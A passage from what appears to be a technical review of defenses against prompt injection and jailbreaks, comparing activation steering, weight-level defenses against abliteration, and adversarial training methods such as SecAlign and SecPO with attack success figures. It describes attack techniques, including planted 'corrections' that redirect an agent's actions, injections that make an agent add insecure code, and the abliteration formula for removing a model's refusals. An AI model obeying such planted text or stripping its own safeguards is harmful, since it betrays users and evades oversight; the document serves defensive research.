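| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 30.7% |

Steering harms ordinary work somewhat more than the table suggests. The figure for gpt-oss-20b was 85.2 percent before Russinovich corrected for unusual space and dash characters, which the benchmark's checker had marked as errors. The edit also makes some text harder for the model to use. When Russinovich placed multiple-choice questions inside a steered tool result, the model's accuracy fell from 81.0 to 70.2 percent, although its accuracy on school mathematics did not change. In an earlier test, two random directions of the same size harmed ordinary tasks more than the chosen one did, so much of the harm seems to come from the size of the edit.

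### What adaptive attackers achieved

On gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B, CounterSteer cut the adaptive attacker's success by about 74 percent, much better than most prompt defenses have managed against attackers who adapt. On gpt-oss-20b, about 84 percent of the remaining success came from AutoDojo's four starting injections. Six rounds of rewriting added 2.8 percentage points, compared with about 7 points against each of the two strongest rival defenses.

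This may mean that rewriting an injection does little to get past the vector, but Russinovich tested no more than six rounds, while Nasr and colleagues allowed their search attack 800 queries.

Many of the attacks that still succeeded were in the banking tasks, where the attack success rate fell from 85.0 percent to 45.8 percent. For example, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill to which an attacker has added a false item. The item isn't an instruction, so a vector that makes the model less likely to obey instructions may have no effect.

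CounterSteer greatly reduced the adaptive attacker's success on two of the three models tested, but the reduction on Llama-3.1-8B was only 7 percentage points, or about a fifth. CachePrune, a rival defense that removes parts of the model's stored record of the untrusted text, did better on that model, with attacks succeeding 25.2 percent of the time. Russinovich argues that Llama-3.1-8B is poorly suited to comparing defenses because it completes only 13 to 15 of 56 ordinary tasks, so attacks often fail without any defense. That may explain the low undefended rate, but not why about four-fifths of the attacker's success remained with CounterSteer.

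Russinovich also tried attackers with more knowledge of the defense. One reran the published recipe and got a direction almost identical to the original (cosine similarity of about 0.975, where the maximum is 1). Suffixes optimised with this direction succeeded in 5 of 12 cases without CounterSteer and 0 of 12 with it.

The attacker with the exact vector and full gradients compromised only 2 of 52 cases on gpt-oss-20b. Optimisation added little, since plain injections without an optimised suffix had compromised one. The same suffixes did no better on the undefended model, where they succeeded in 22 cases and plain injections succeeded in 26. The test therefore provides little evidence about how the defense would hold up against a better optimiser. With 52 cases, the attacker's true success rate could also be as high as 13 percent. A similar test on Qwen3-30B had only 16 cases, and Russinovich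 treats it as inconclusive.

A simpler attack did more damage. Russinovich took 18 tool hijacks and 18 parameter manipulations and tried 24 wordings of each, varying the tone and the authority claimed. In a tool hijack, the attacker gets the agent to use a tool the user's task doesn't call for, such as an email tool when the user asked for a summary. In a parameter manipulation, the agent uses the right tool but with a detail the attacker supplied.

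At least one wording worked in 3 of the 18 tool hijacks and in 13 of the 18 parameter manipulations. The wordings came largely from the set Russinovich used to fit the direction, so unfamiliar wordings might work in more of the tool hijacks.

CounterSteer reduced the success rate of parameter manipulation from 70.8 percent of attempts to 30.3 percent. All 18 cases fell to at least one wording without the defense, but five resisted all 24 attempts with it. If attempts had been independent, a 30.3 percent success rate would have broken nearly every case, so the defense seems to protect some cases well and others hardly at all. Only one case fell when Russinovich required the agent to pass on the attacker's exact text.

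Two other defenses that act while the model is running did worse in the same search, which broke 17 cases for one and 18 for the other. The search broke only one case for SecAlign, which trains the model to resist injections, but it used kinds of wording that had appeared in SecAlign's training.

### Why changed details get through

Suppose a user asks an agent to send meeting minutes to a colleague, and an attacker has added a note to the minutes giving a "corrected" email address. The agent sends the right document with the right tool, but to the attacker, and it never has to drop the user's task for another one.

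CounterSteer cut the success of fixed attacks of this kind by 83 to 98 percent on four models. But the adaptive search succeeded, partly because it included bland corrections, while Russinovich had fitted the direction to planted text that claimed authority. In his tests, the edit cut the success of authoritative wordings by 65 to 79 percent but that of bare instructions by only 34 percent. This is overfitting to a style of attack, which an attacker can exploit without knowing or changing the vector.

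Fitting the direction to more bland wordings might not be enough. Russinovich trained simple classifiers to predict from the activations whether a manipulation would succeed. The classifiers scored 0.53 on activations from the planted text (guessing gives 0.5) and did no better on the tokens between that text and the start of the answer. They scored between 0.82 and 0.90 on activations from the point where the model wrote the altered detail.

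That point typically comes about 1,300 characters into the output. By then the model has often quoted the planted sentence in its own reasoning, where CounterSteer makes no edits. Russinovich tried steering the model as it wrote, but this made no clear difference. Attacks succeeded in 4 of 65 cases with the extra steering and 5 of 65 without it, and the wording search still broke 11 of 18 cases. The activations at that point may only reflect a decision the model has already made.

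The classifiers were simple, so they could have missed a more complex signal earlier. Russinovich interprets the result as a limit of using one fixed direction on the untrusted text, and recommends adding ordinary software that checks where each detail came from before the agent acts on it.

### How much weight a builder's own tests can carry

Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, designed CounterSteer and ran all of these tests himself. As precautions, he fixed the test plans in advance, used ordinary code instead of a language model to decide whether an attack had succeeded, and released the data and attack software.

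One of the precautions, testing on new cases, led Russinovich to reject a modified version of CounterSteer that had looked better than the original during development. In development, webpage parameter manipulations succeeded 6.3 percent of the time against the modified version and 12.6 percent against the original. On the new cases, they succeeded 16.7 percent of the time against the modified version and 4.2 percent against the original. He had selected the modified version using the same kinds of attack he used to tune it.

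Even so, a defense's builders have less reason than outsiders to keep looking for an attack that breaks it. The builders of JBShield, a jailbreak defense, had reported an attack success rate of zero. When Derya and Sunar retested it, adaptive attacks succeeded up to 30.7 percent of the time against the part that edits activations. No outside team appears to have published a comparable test of CounterSteer.

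CounterSteer and at least one other activation defense have undergone adaptive tests, in which the attacker knows the defense, but such tests are rare for agents. According to Russinovich, no paper on the most closely related methods reports one. His own tests of AGRI and CachePrune partly fill that gap, although his own defense competes with both.

*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) defends against jailbreaks with a classifier trained to recognize unsafe activations. As the model writes, the software checks each new activation. If the classifier judges it unsafe, the software makes the smallest change that moves it back toward the safe side, so the direction of the change can differ from one token to the next. The paper compares this defense with a plain steering vector, computed by subtracting average activations, under an attack optimized against each defended model.

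| Model | Static attacks, no defense | Static attacks, BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, no defense | Adaptive attack, plain vector | Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70.0% | 62.0% | 53.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74.0% | 78.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62.0% | 58.0% | 24.8% |

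The plain vector gave almost no protection against adaptive attacks, and it did little against static attacks on three of the four models. BarrierSteer nearly eliminated static attacks on every model, but its results under adaptive attack ranged from excellent on Llama 2 to poor on Gemma. The Gemma result also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 23 points.

Making the push 30 times stronger on Qwen2 lowered the adaptive attack's success rate to 1.3 percent, but the model then refused 69.7 percent of safe questions that sound dangerous, up from 27.6 percent with no defense. Tran and colleagues say that BarrierSteer preserves ordinary performance at the lower strength. Most of their scores support this, but Qwen2's accuracy on school mathematics fell by nearly half, from 24.9 to 13.0 percent.

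Other builders have also tested their defenses against attackers with full knowledge of them. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) defends against prompt injection by having software label each token with its source and training a model to adjust its attention based on the labels. GCG succeeded 50.7 percent of the time without the defense and 1.4 percent with it, after 2,000 optimisation steps per attack. The paper attributes this to the fact that an attacker can't change a label by changing the text. But an attack doesn't have to change the label if the model can still be persuaded by text that carries it, so the measured result is better evidence of the defense's strength than the explanation is. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also tests its steering, on models that read images, against an attacker who knows the vectors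 and their strengths.

Steering can also make a model less safe by accident. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that when a developer added a fixed vector to make a model more useful, the model became easier to jailbreak, even though the attacker could only send ordinary messages and read the replies. Blocking attackers' access to the activations therefore doesn't guarantee that the operator's own edits are safe.

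### When the attacker can edit activations

Someone who downloads the model can leave out CounterSteer, AdaSteer or BarrierSteer, because all three run alongside the weights. This attacker can also use steering to jailbreak the model. In *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking*, Chen, Dong and Xie (2026) edited the activations of models that developers had hardened against jailbreaks, and raised the average harmfulness score from 6 to 70 percent.

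The attacker can also remove the model's own refusals for good. Many of the matrices $W$ inside a model write their results into its activations. "Abliteration" replaces each of them with

$$W' = (I - \hat r \hat r^{\top})\,W,$$

where $I$ is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. The edited model can no longer write anything along the refusal direction, and anyone can copy and share it. Free tools automate the process.

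In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent abliteration by changing the weights before release so that the refusal direction is hard to find. Abliteration depends on harmful and harmless requests having different average activations. INSEP trains the model so that the two groups of activations overlap along the line between their averages, while the model still refuses harmful requests.

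The training uses a measure of how separate the groups are. If $p$ is a request's reading along the refusal direction, the separation is

$$d = \frac{(\text{mean } p_{\text{harmful}} - \text{mean } p_{\text{harmless}})^2}{\text{variance of } p_{\text{harmful}} + \text{variance of } p_{\text{harmless}}}.$$

In the invented example, the harmful requests have readings of 7.2 and 8.4, and the harmless ones 2.2 and 3.4. The means differ by 5 and each variance is 0.36, which gives a separation of about 35. If training reduced the difference between the means to 0.5 without changing the variances, the separation would fall to about 0.35.

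Each training step starts with 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. The algorithm simulates an attacker by picking the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart, then adjusts the weights to reduce the separation between the two groups. Other terms in the objective preserve the model's normal refusals and answers, and train it to refuse even when its response has been prefilled with an agreement.

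Brugere and colleagues tested the defense on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, against prefilling and four attacks that edit the weights. They scored the harm in the answers from 0 to 1. Averaged over all models and attacks, the defense lowered the score from 0.50 to 0.08. Against Heretic, an automated abliteration tool that was the strongest attack on every undefended model, it lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.08. A few rival defenses scored lower on individual models, but only by damaging the models. One scored near zero on a small Llama model, but it also refused 86 percent of harmless requests.

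The defended model still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests. On Llama-3.2-1B, a classifier using only the refusal direction scored 0.997 before training and 0.488 afterwards, about chance. A classifier using the best single direction still scored 0.999. An attacker could remove that direction instead, but doing so left the harm score at only 0.04, compared with 0.40 when Brugere and colleagues did the same to the undefended model. This second direction seems to reflect what a request is about more than whether the model will refuse it.

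These attackers had to recompute the refusal direction on the defended model, which makes the test stronger than if they had reused an old direction. But their prompts largely came from the same collections as INSEP's training data. In a check on Llama-3.2-1B with prompts from a separate collection, the harm score was still 0.03, compared with 0.49 without any defense.

INSEP reduces the separation at the last token of the prompt, so Brugere and colleagues also tested an attacker who could choose among the last five tokens. This raised the highest harm score to 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the undefended model. Training INSEP on all five positions lowered the score to 0.13 but took more than three times as many steps. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who uses optimisation to search the defended model for a new direction that removes its refusals.

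An attacker with the weights can fine-tune the model instead of using a direction. After 100 steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples, the model protected by INSEP had a harm score of 0.72, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.73.

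## Training models on attacks

Fine-tuning removed the protection that INSEP had built into a model's weights, but developers can also fine-tune a model to resist attacks. An attacker who can only write text then has no defensive suffix or shield prompt to override. The main danger is that the model overfits to the attacks used in training.

### The minimax objective

Let $\theta$ be the model's weights, $\hat x$ an ordinary input, $y$ the response the developer wants, and $C(\hat x)$ the set of versions of that input an attacker could produce. The loss $L$ is small when the model gives the right response. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, write the standard objective of adversarial training as

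$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(\hat x, y)}\Big[\max_{x \in C(\hat x)} L(\theta, x, y)\Big].$$

The attacker looks for the input that does the most damage to the current model, and the developer adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. Training alternates between the two, so each round of attacks targets the updated model.

It is much cheaper to prepare all the attacks before training begins. If $A$ is a fixed way of turning an ordinary input into an attacked one, the objective becomes

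$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(\hat x, y)}\big[L(\theta, A(\hat x), y)\big].$$

This loss can never exceed the worst-case loss, but it can be far below it. Suppose one type of injection succeeds against a model 80 percent of the time and another succeeds 70 percent of the time. Training on the first type might cut its success rate to 5 percent and leave the other at 70. The fixed objective would then be nearly minimized, but under the minimax objective, the attacker would have switched to the second type as soon as it became more effective.

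The minimax objective covers only the attacks in $C$, and only those that the search can find. For images, researchers usually let $C$ contain small changes to the pixels, which gradient-based methods can search well. An attacker can send a language model nearly any text, and no known search covers all of it.

### What worked for image classifiers

In 2015, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues trained image classifiers on adversarial examples made with a single gradient step. Researchers later found that a classifier could learn to make this step point in a direction useless to the attacker. Such a classifier resisted the attack used in training but failed against attacks that took several smaller steps.

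Madry and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, searched for attacks in many small steps and repeated the search against the current classifier throughout training. They argued that if the search finds the worst case, adjusting the weights to fix that case also lowers the worst-case loss. Their classifier for small color photographs correctly classified about 87 percent of ordinary images and 46 percent of attacked ones.

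That second figure held up when Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from the same conference. They broke most of them, but they measured 47 percent accuracy on attacked images for this one and could not refute its claims. The robustness was real but limited, since the classifier still got more than half of the attacked images wrong and the result applied only to pixel changes up to a fixed size.

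Nasr and colleagues take this history as a warning that training language models on fixed or weak attacks will fail too.

### Training against jailbreaks

R2D2, a defense that Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024 with the HarmBench benchmark, followed the minimax approach fairly closely. It kept a pool of adversarial suffixes, improved them against the current model with greedy coordinate search, and trained the model to refuse requests containing them. This made the model much harder to jailbreak with the same search.

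Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, then broke R2D2 on 100 percent of their test requests. They noticed that R2D2 was sensitive to prompts that teach by example, and built their attack on such a prompt. R2D2's developers had regenerated their attacks throughout training, but always by the same method, so they had searched only part of the objective's $C$, and the new attack lay outside that part.

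*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, by Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), tries to avoid depending on particular attacks. It changes how the model represents harmful text, whatever prompt led to it. If $h_0$ is an activation in the original model and $h_\theta$ the same activation in the model under training, the method minimises

$$\max\big(0, \cos(h_0, h_\theta)\big)$$

on harmful text and the distance between $h_0$ and $h_\theta$ on ordinary text. Once the model starts to produce something harmful, its activations should turn away from those that would let it continue.

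Nasr and colleagues defeated circuit breakers on 100 percent of their HarmBench cases with the reinforcement-learning attack. They list circuit breakers among defenses trained on existing attacks, but the method's main training data are harmful requests and answers, which don't need to include jailbreaks. Its failure is therefore weaker evidence about the choice of training attacks than R2D2's failure is.

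Latent adversarial training keeps the minimax structure but moves the attack inside the model. The simulated attacker adds a small change $\delta$ to the activations, and the developer trains the model to behave well anyway:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, h + \delta, y)\Big].$$

Activations are continuous, so gradients can be used to search them as efficiently as pixels. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, the aim is to protect against failures for which the developer has no examples. The paper also describes a related method by Xhonneux and colleagues, which perturbs the numerical form of the input tokens and produced some robustness to text attacks as well.

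The simulated attacker still differs from a real one. A person typing a prompt can't make an arbitrary small change to the activations, but can make a large one by writing something different. Training against changes within a radius of $\epsilon$ gives no protection against larger ones. The paper on SecPO, a defense against prompt injection, reports that optimising the input's numerical form, tried as a way to generate training attacks with less compute, was not effective.

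### StruQ and SecAlign

One advantage of training against prompt injection over training against jailbreaks is that the developer knows the right answer. The model should respond as though the injection weren't there.

StruQ marks the trusted instruction and the untrusted data with separate delimiters, plants instructions in the data, and trains the model to answer the trusted instruction. SecAlign also trains the model not to give the answer the attacker wants. In one example from the SecAlign paper, the user asks for a Python function that checks whether a number is prime, and someone has added a question about whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred response is the function, and the rejected response is that dinosaurs are extinct.

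Chen and colleagues argue that StruQ's omission matters because a language model has so many possible outputs that making one good answer more likely does little to make a particular bad one less likely. In their measurements, SecAlign reduced the probability of the attacker's answer far more than StruQ did.

Both defenses use attacks fixed in advance. About 90 percent of SecAlign's training injections simply append an instruction to the data, and the rest use a fake completion. The attacks are fixed because optimizing them for each example would take too much GPU time. Greedy coordinate search took more than half an hour per example, so attacking a training set of 19,000 examples just once would take about 9,500 GPU hours.

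The first results were nevertheless encouraging. The SecAlign paper tested the trained models against three kinds of optimised attack, none of which had appeared in training. On a Mistral model, the strongest attack succeeded 89 percent of the time with no defense, 27 percent with StruQ and 1 percent with SecAlign. On Llama 3, the rates were 97, 45 and 8 percent. The attacks all had the same narrow goal of making the response begin with the word "hacked".

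A different kind of overfitting appeared in larger models. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied SecAlign to Llama-3.3-70B, and the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks the model completed fell from 59.8 percent to 6.2 percent. Every training injection had come at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore the last instruction. In an agent's prompt, that was often the user's own request, and the model gave no response.

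Meta-SecAlign puts about half the injections at the beginning of the data instead. It also uses the undefended model's own answers as training targets, so the model doesn't also have to learn another model's style. With these changes, the trained model completed 84.5 percent of the ordinary tasks, and fixed injections succeeded 1.9 percent of the time.

Optimised attacks succeeded much more often. On a simpler set of cases, greedy coordinate search succeeded 47.1 percent of the time against the 70-billion-parameter model and 20.7 percent against an 8-billion-parameter one. It succeeded slightly more often against the original SecAlign, at 53.8 and 28.8 percent respectively.

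Nasr and colleagues achieved higher attack success rates. Their reinforcement-learning attack beat StruQ in every case they tried, often with text disguised as a message from the system. Their search attack raised the success rate against Meta-SecAlign on AgentDojo from 2 to 96 percent. Meta-SecAlign's developers now acknowledge that it can't resist strong adaptive attacks.

### Why one SecAlign model seemed so much stronger

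Russinovich got a very different result when he fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b with SecAlign as a comparison for CounterSteer. He searched for a wording that would change one detail of the agent's action, and found one in all 18 cases without a defense, 13 with CounterSteer, and only 1 with SecAlign.

| | Test of Meta-SecAlign | Test of the gpt-oss-20b fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Nasr and colleagues | Russinovich |
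| Attacker | A model that rewrites its best earlier attempts | A fixed grid of wordings |
| Attempts per case | Up to 800 | 24 |
| Wordings | Invented during the attack | From families used in the defense's training |
| Result | 96% | 1 of 18 cases |

The last two differences in method probably matter most. Because the wordings were familiar from training, the test mainly measured how well the model had learned what it was trained to do. It could not show how the model would respond to wordings from other sources.

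The number of attempts also matters, because an attack that rarely succeeds within 24 attempts may often succeed within 800. One success in 432 attempts is about 0.2 percent. If each attempt independently had that chance, an attacker with 800 attempts would succeed at least once in about 80 percent of cases. This is only an illustration, since real attempts aren't independent and some cases may resist every wording. With only 18 cases, the true share that 24 wordings can break could also be as high as about 26 percent.

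Meta-SecAlign training failed to protect models of quite different sizes and families once the attacker could adapt. *SecPO* reports that the 800-attempt search succeeded in 78.8 percent of AgentDojo cases against Qwen3.6-27B with this training, compared with 81.3 percent against the undefended model. On a set of simpler tasks, the same kind of search succeeded 89.1 percent of the time against an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained the same way.

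Russinovich also ran an adaptive attack on his own fine-tune, which brings the two results closer together. AutoDojo's attacker did about as well against SecAlign as against CounterSteer, and on banking tasks it succeeded 47 percent of the time. That is still a large improvement over no defense, but far from the near-perfect result with familiar wordings.

Nobody seems to have run the full 800-attempt search on this fine-tune. Until someone does, the 1 in 18 result is good evidence that training can teach a model to resist a known family of attacks, including the variations that got past CounterSteer, but weak evidence about unfamiliar attacks.

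### Training on stronger attacks

SecPO tests more directly whether the training attacks were the problem. Its developers start from the same simple injections as Meta-SecAlign but strengthen each one against the current model before training on it. A second language model proposes eight versions, a judge scores how far each one diverts the model, and the best goes into the next round. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the developers train the model on the winner.

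Searching for attacks with a language model is easy to run in parallel, which keeps the cost manageable. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama took 18 hours on 16 GPUs (288 GPU-hours), plus fees for the attacking and judging models.

SecPO also changes what the model learns from each attack. Let $\Delta_\theta(x)$ be how much more likely the model finds the right response than the attacker's, on a logarithmic scale, and let $\Delta_0$ be the same quantity for the undefended model. SecAlign minimises

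$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(x) - \Delta_0(x)]\big),$$

where $x$ is the input with the injection, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. This rewards the model for doing better than the undefended model did under the same attack. But the undefended model may have been completely fooled, so even a mediocre response can look like good progress. SecPO replaces $\Delta_0(x)$ with $\Delta_0(\hat x)$, the undefended model's preference when there is no injection.

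In an example with invented numbers, the undefended model scores $-20$ with an injection and $+30$ without one, and the model in training has reached $+10$. SecAlign's training signal depends on the gain from the starting point, which is 30 points, so it has faded to about 5 percent of full strength. SecPO's signal depends on the distance left to the goal, which is 20 points, so it is still at 88 percent.

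The developers tested the trained models with three attacks they had not used in training. Two of them, Nasr and colleagues' search attack and TAP, had up to 800 attempts each. The third, from *PISmith* (2026), uses reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against each defended model and then gives it ten attempts per case. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on simple instruction-following tasks.

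| Model and training | Search | TAP | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, simple injections (Meta-SecAlign) | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, optimised injections | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, optimised injections and the new loss | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, simple injections (Meta-SecAlign) | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, optimised injections | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% |
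| Qwen3.6-27B, optimised injections and the new loss | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% |

These are large gains against attackers who adapted after the training was over, and average scores on ordinary benchmarks barely moved. On AgentDojo, the search succeeded in 8.8 percent of cases against the Qwen model, compared with 78.8 percent for the Meta-SecAlign version. That comparison used only 80 cases, so the true rate for the Qwen model could be as high as 17 percent. The test was probably faithful to the original search attack, since the person who developed that attack for Nasr and colleagues also co-wrote the SecPO paper.

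The Qwen results complicate the lesson from image classifiers. The developers trained Qwen on a fixed set of injections that they had optimised against Llama, instead of generating new attacks against Qwen during training. With the old loss, the fixed set helped Qwen less against the search attack than regenerated attacks had helped Llama. With the new loss, the two models ended up almost equal. The models differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but fixed attacks can produce some robustness to new ones if the fixed attacks are strong and varied enough.

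*SecPO* reports a better-controlled experiment that supports the same conclusion. It compares two versions of Qwen trained with another recipe, SecOPD, on data that differed only in the injections. The search attack succeeded 86.7 percent of the time against the version trained on simple injections and 34.4 percent against the version trained on optimised ones.

All the training attacks were text, but the trained Qwen model also resisted instructions that an adaptive attacker had written onto images. None of those attacks succeeded in up to 1,600 attempts, but they succeeded 77 to 100 percent of the time against Meta-SecAlign, depending on the goal. The Qwen model's resistance is hard to explain as memory of particular wordings.

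SecPO's developers read 147 of the attacks that still worked and found that many presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, the user asked the agent to repair a software environment, and a note planted in the project said that the tests would pass only if the agent also added insecure code. The agent repaired the environment and added the code. In more than half of the successful attacks on one benchmark, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

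Such injections also beat the sandwich defense. It may be hard to train a model to resist them because a useful agent has to follow some guidance in what it reads, such as a real note about what the tests require. SecPO trains the model to ignore instructions in data, and its developers consider getting a model to follow only the appropriate instructions an open problem.

SecPO also raised the average cost of a successful AgentDojo attack on Qwen to $34.90, from $5.92 without a defense, and the average number of queries to 227, from 109. An attacker hoping to steal a large sum would hardly notice the difference, but most attacks would fail.

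### Attack-and-retrain programs at the laboratories

Large developers have the computing power to repeat this process for each new model. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), companies commonly run an automated attacker against a model before release and then train the model on the successful attacks.

Google DeepMind has published unusually detailed results for Gemini 2.5. In its main test, a user asks the assistant to summarize an email or a calendar event, and a planted instruction tells the assistant to send the user's passport number to the attacker. The attacker doesn't know what the conversation contains and has to find one text that works across many conversations.

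The developers generated thousands of successful attacks with three search methods and trained the model to do what the user had asked. The training included attacks through the email tool but not the calendar tool. They then ran all three searches again against the trained model.

| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
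| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The attacks' average success rate fell from about 89 to 42 percent. It fell most for beam search, which adds random-looking tokens. TAP's attacks are in ordinary language, and their success rate fell by almost half in the email test. But they remained almost as effective against the unfamiliar calendar tool.

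A set of 1,799 prompts optimised against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92 percent of the time on that model and 18 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5. The developers say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had only replayed these old attacks.

Even the repeated searches used the same three methods as the training, so they can't show how Gemini 2.5 would do against a new one. The two generations of Gemini being compared also differ in more than this training, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* notes that models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack, so the training may have achieved more than the table suggests.

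In the hardest case, a warning in the prompt reduced the attack's success more than adversarial training did. With a warning not to reveal private information, TAP's success rate in the calendar test was 10.8 percent on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2 percent on the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5. But the warning forbids exactly what the attacker wanted, and it would also hinder a user who wanted to share a passport number.

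OpenAI went further for its Atlas browser by training the attacker too. The attacker tests its injections in a simulator before submitting one. In December 2025, after this attacker found a new class of injections, OpenAI trained Atlas's agent on them and released the new version to all Atlas users. Its announcement doesn't give attack success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. OpenAI expects prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

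With GPT-Red, OpenAI trained the attacker and defenders at the same time. This is the closest any laboratory has come to the minimax objective at full scale. The attacker faces a population of defenders, which discourages it from specialising in one model's quirks. Wallace and colleagues say the training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs.

Such training can stall if the defender gets too far ahead, because the attacker then rarely succeeds and has little to learn from. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) deals with this by training the attacker alone at first, starting with easier tasks. An attacker may also keep repeating a trick that works. *PIPETTE* notes that recent methods try to prevent this by rewarding differences in wording, though the attacker may still produce many versions of a single idea.

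OpenAI's results show progress, but attackers still have the advantage. The company has used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train every main model since GPT-5.2. The finished GPT-Red still found working attacks on all of those models, up to and including GPT-5.5. One of these attacks put fake reasoning in a search result, much as Ye and colleagues put it in users' messages.

In the 800-attempt search on AgentDojo, however, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the SecPO model, helped by several proprietary safeguards. A model can thus look strong against a public attack but weak against an attacker trained on closely related models.

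OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red itself. According to *PISmith*, OpenAI found several times fewer failures than with the previous model on its hardest test of direct injections, and no measurable loss of general ability. This ratio doesn't show how often attacks still succeed. The most informative follow-up would be to train a new attacker from scratch against GPT-5.6, because GPT-5.5 had also improved on its predecessors before a stronger attacker appeared. Wallace and colleagues themselves describe robustness as far from solved.

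Laboratories have some lasting advantages over outside attackers. OpenAI's attacker for Atlas could read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders never see. SecPO's developers found that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refused to help construct injections, but several Chinese open-weight models agreed. If that difference lasts, developers may be able to train against better attackers than most criminals can use.

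A company that hosts its model can retrain it after an attack, but it can't retrain copies that people have already downloaded. SecPO's weights are public, so anyone can test attacks on a private copy for as long as they like. A later version can fix the weaknesses they find, but only for users who install it.

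## Whether defenses not built from attacks do better

Adaptive attackers have beaten most defenses built from attack techniques. This is evidence against building defenses from attacks only if comparable defenses built in other ways hold up better.

### What a fair comparison needs

To isolate the effect of a defense's origin, researchers would have to compare defenses on the same model and benchmark, against the same attacker with the same budget. The model matters because some models, such as GPT-5 Mini in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, resist many attacks without an added defense, so almost any defense would look better on them.

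The attack budget can matter even more. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li changed only the number of rounds, keeping the scenarios, attackers and defending models the same. The attackers succeeded at most 1 percent of the time with their first message and 8.3 to 19.0 percent over 15 rounds. Pooling the results of three attacking models uncovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best model found alone. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the strongest defenses that relied on the model's own judgment collapsed only after 247 to 277 rounds, so a 200-round test would have missed their failure.

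Benign utility has to match as well, because a defense can gain security by making the model ignore part of what it reads. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this with planted questions. Suppose a user asks for all the universities named in a document, and someone has inserted the question "Which state is Stanford University in?" A model that answers "California" has obeyed the planted text. A model that adds Stanford to the list has treated the text as data, and one that leaves Stanford out has ignored it. Most benchmarks would count the last two as equally secure.

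None of the 48 configurations tested did well on both measures. Without a defense, Llama 3.3 70B ignored only 3.5 percent of the planted questions but answered more than half of them. With SecAlign, it answered only 0.7 percent but ignored 29 percent. These results show that improving security can make a model ignore more of the planted questions. They don't show how well the defenses would withstand an adaptive attack, because the questions were fixed in advance.

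It also isn't always clear whether a defense was built from attacks. PIGuard, PromptGuard and the Protect AI detector are borderline cases. They are small classifiers trained on a mixture of ordinary text and known attacks, so they can overfit to those attacks, but they don't reuse an attack technique for defense as a shield prompt does. Spotlighting, which only marks text with delimiters, is a clearer example of a defense not built from attacks.

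### The same search against different defenses

The adaptive search that beat Spotlighting and MELON also beat four filters. In Nasr and colleagues' main results, it succeeded in at least 90 percent of cases against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and in 71 percent against PIGuard.

Their results for Llama 3.3 70B allow a more direct comparison, because Meta-SecAlign is a version of that model trained on injections. Every defense also faced the same benchmark and the same budget of 800 queries.

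| Defense on Llama 3.3 70B | Built from attacks? | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.7% | 35% | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Yes | 73.2% | 5% | 96% |
| Spotlighting | No | 39.2% | 28% | 99% |
| Repeating the user's request | No | 53.6% | 25% | 100% |
| MELON | No | 57.7% | 23% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | Borderline | 57.7% | 35% | 99% |
| Protect AI | Borderline | 28.9% | 31% | 94% |
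| PIGuard | Borderline | 30.9% | 1% | 61% |
| Model Armor | Not public | 50.5% | 33% | 82% |

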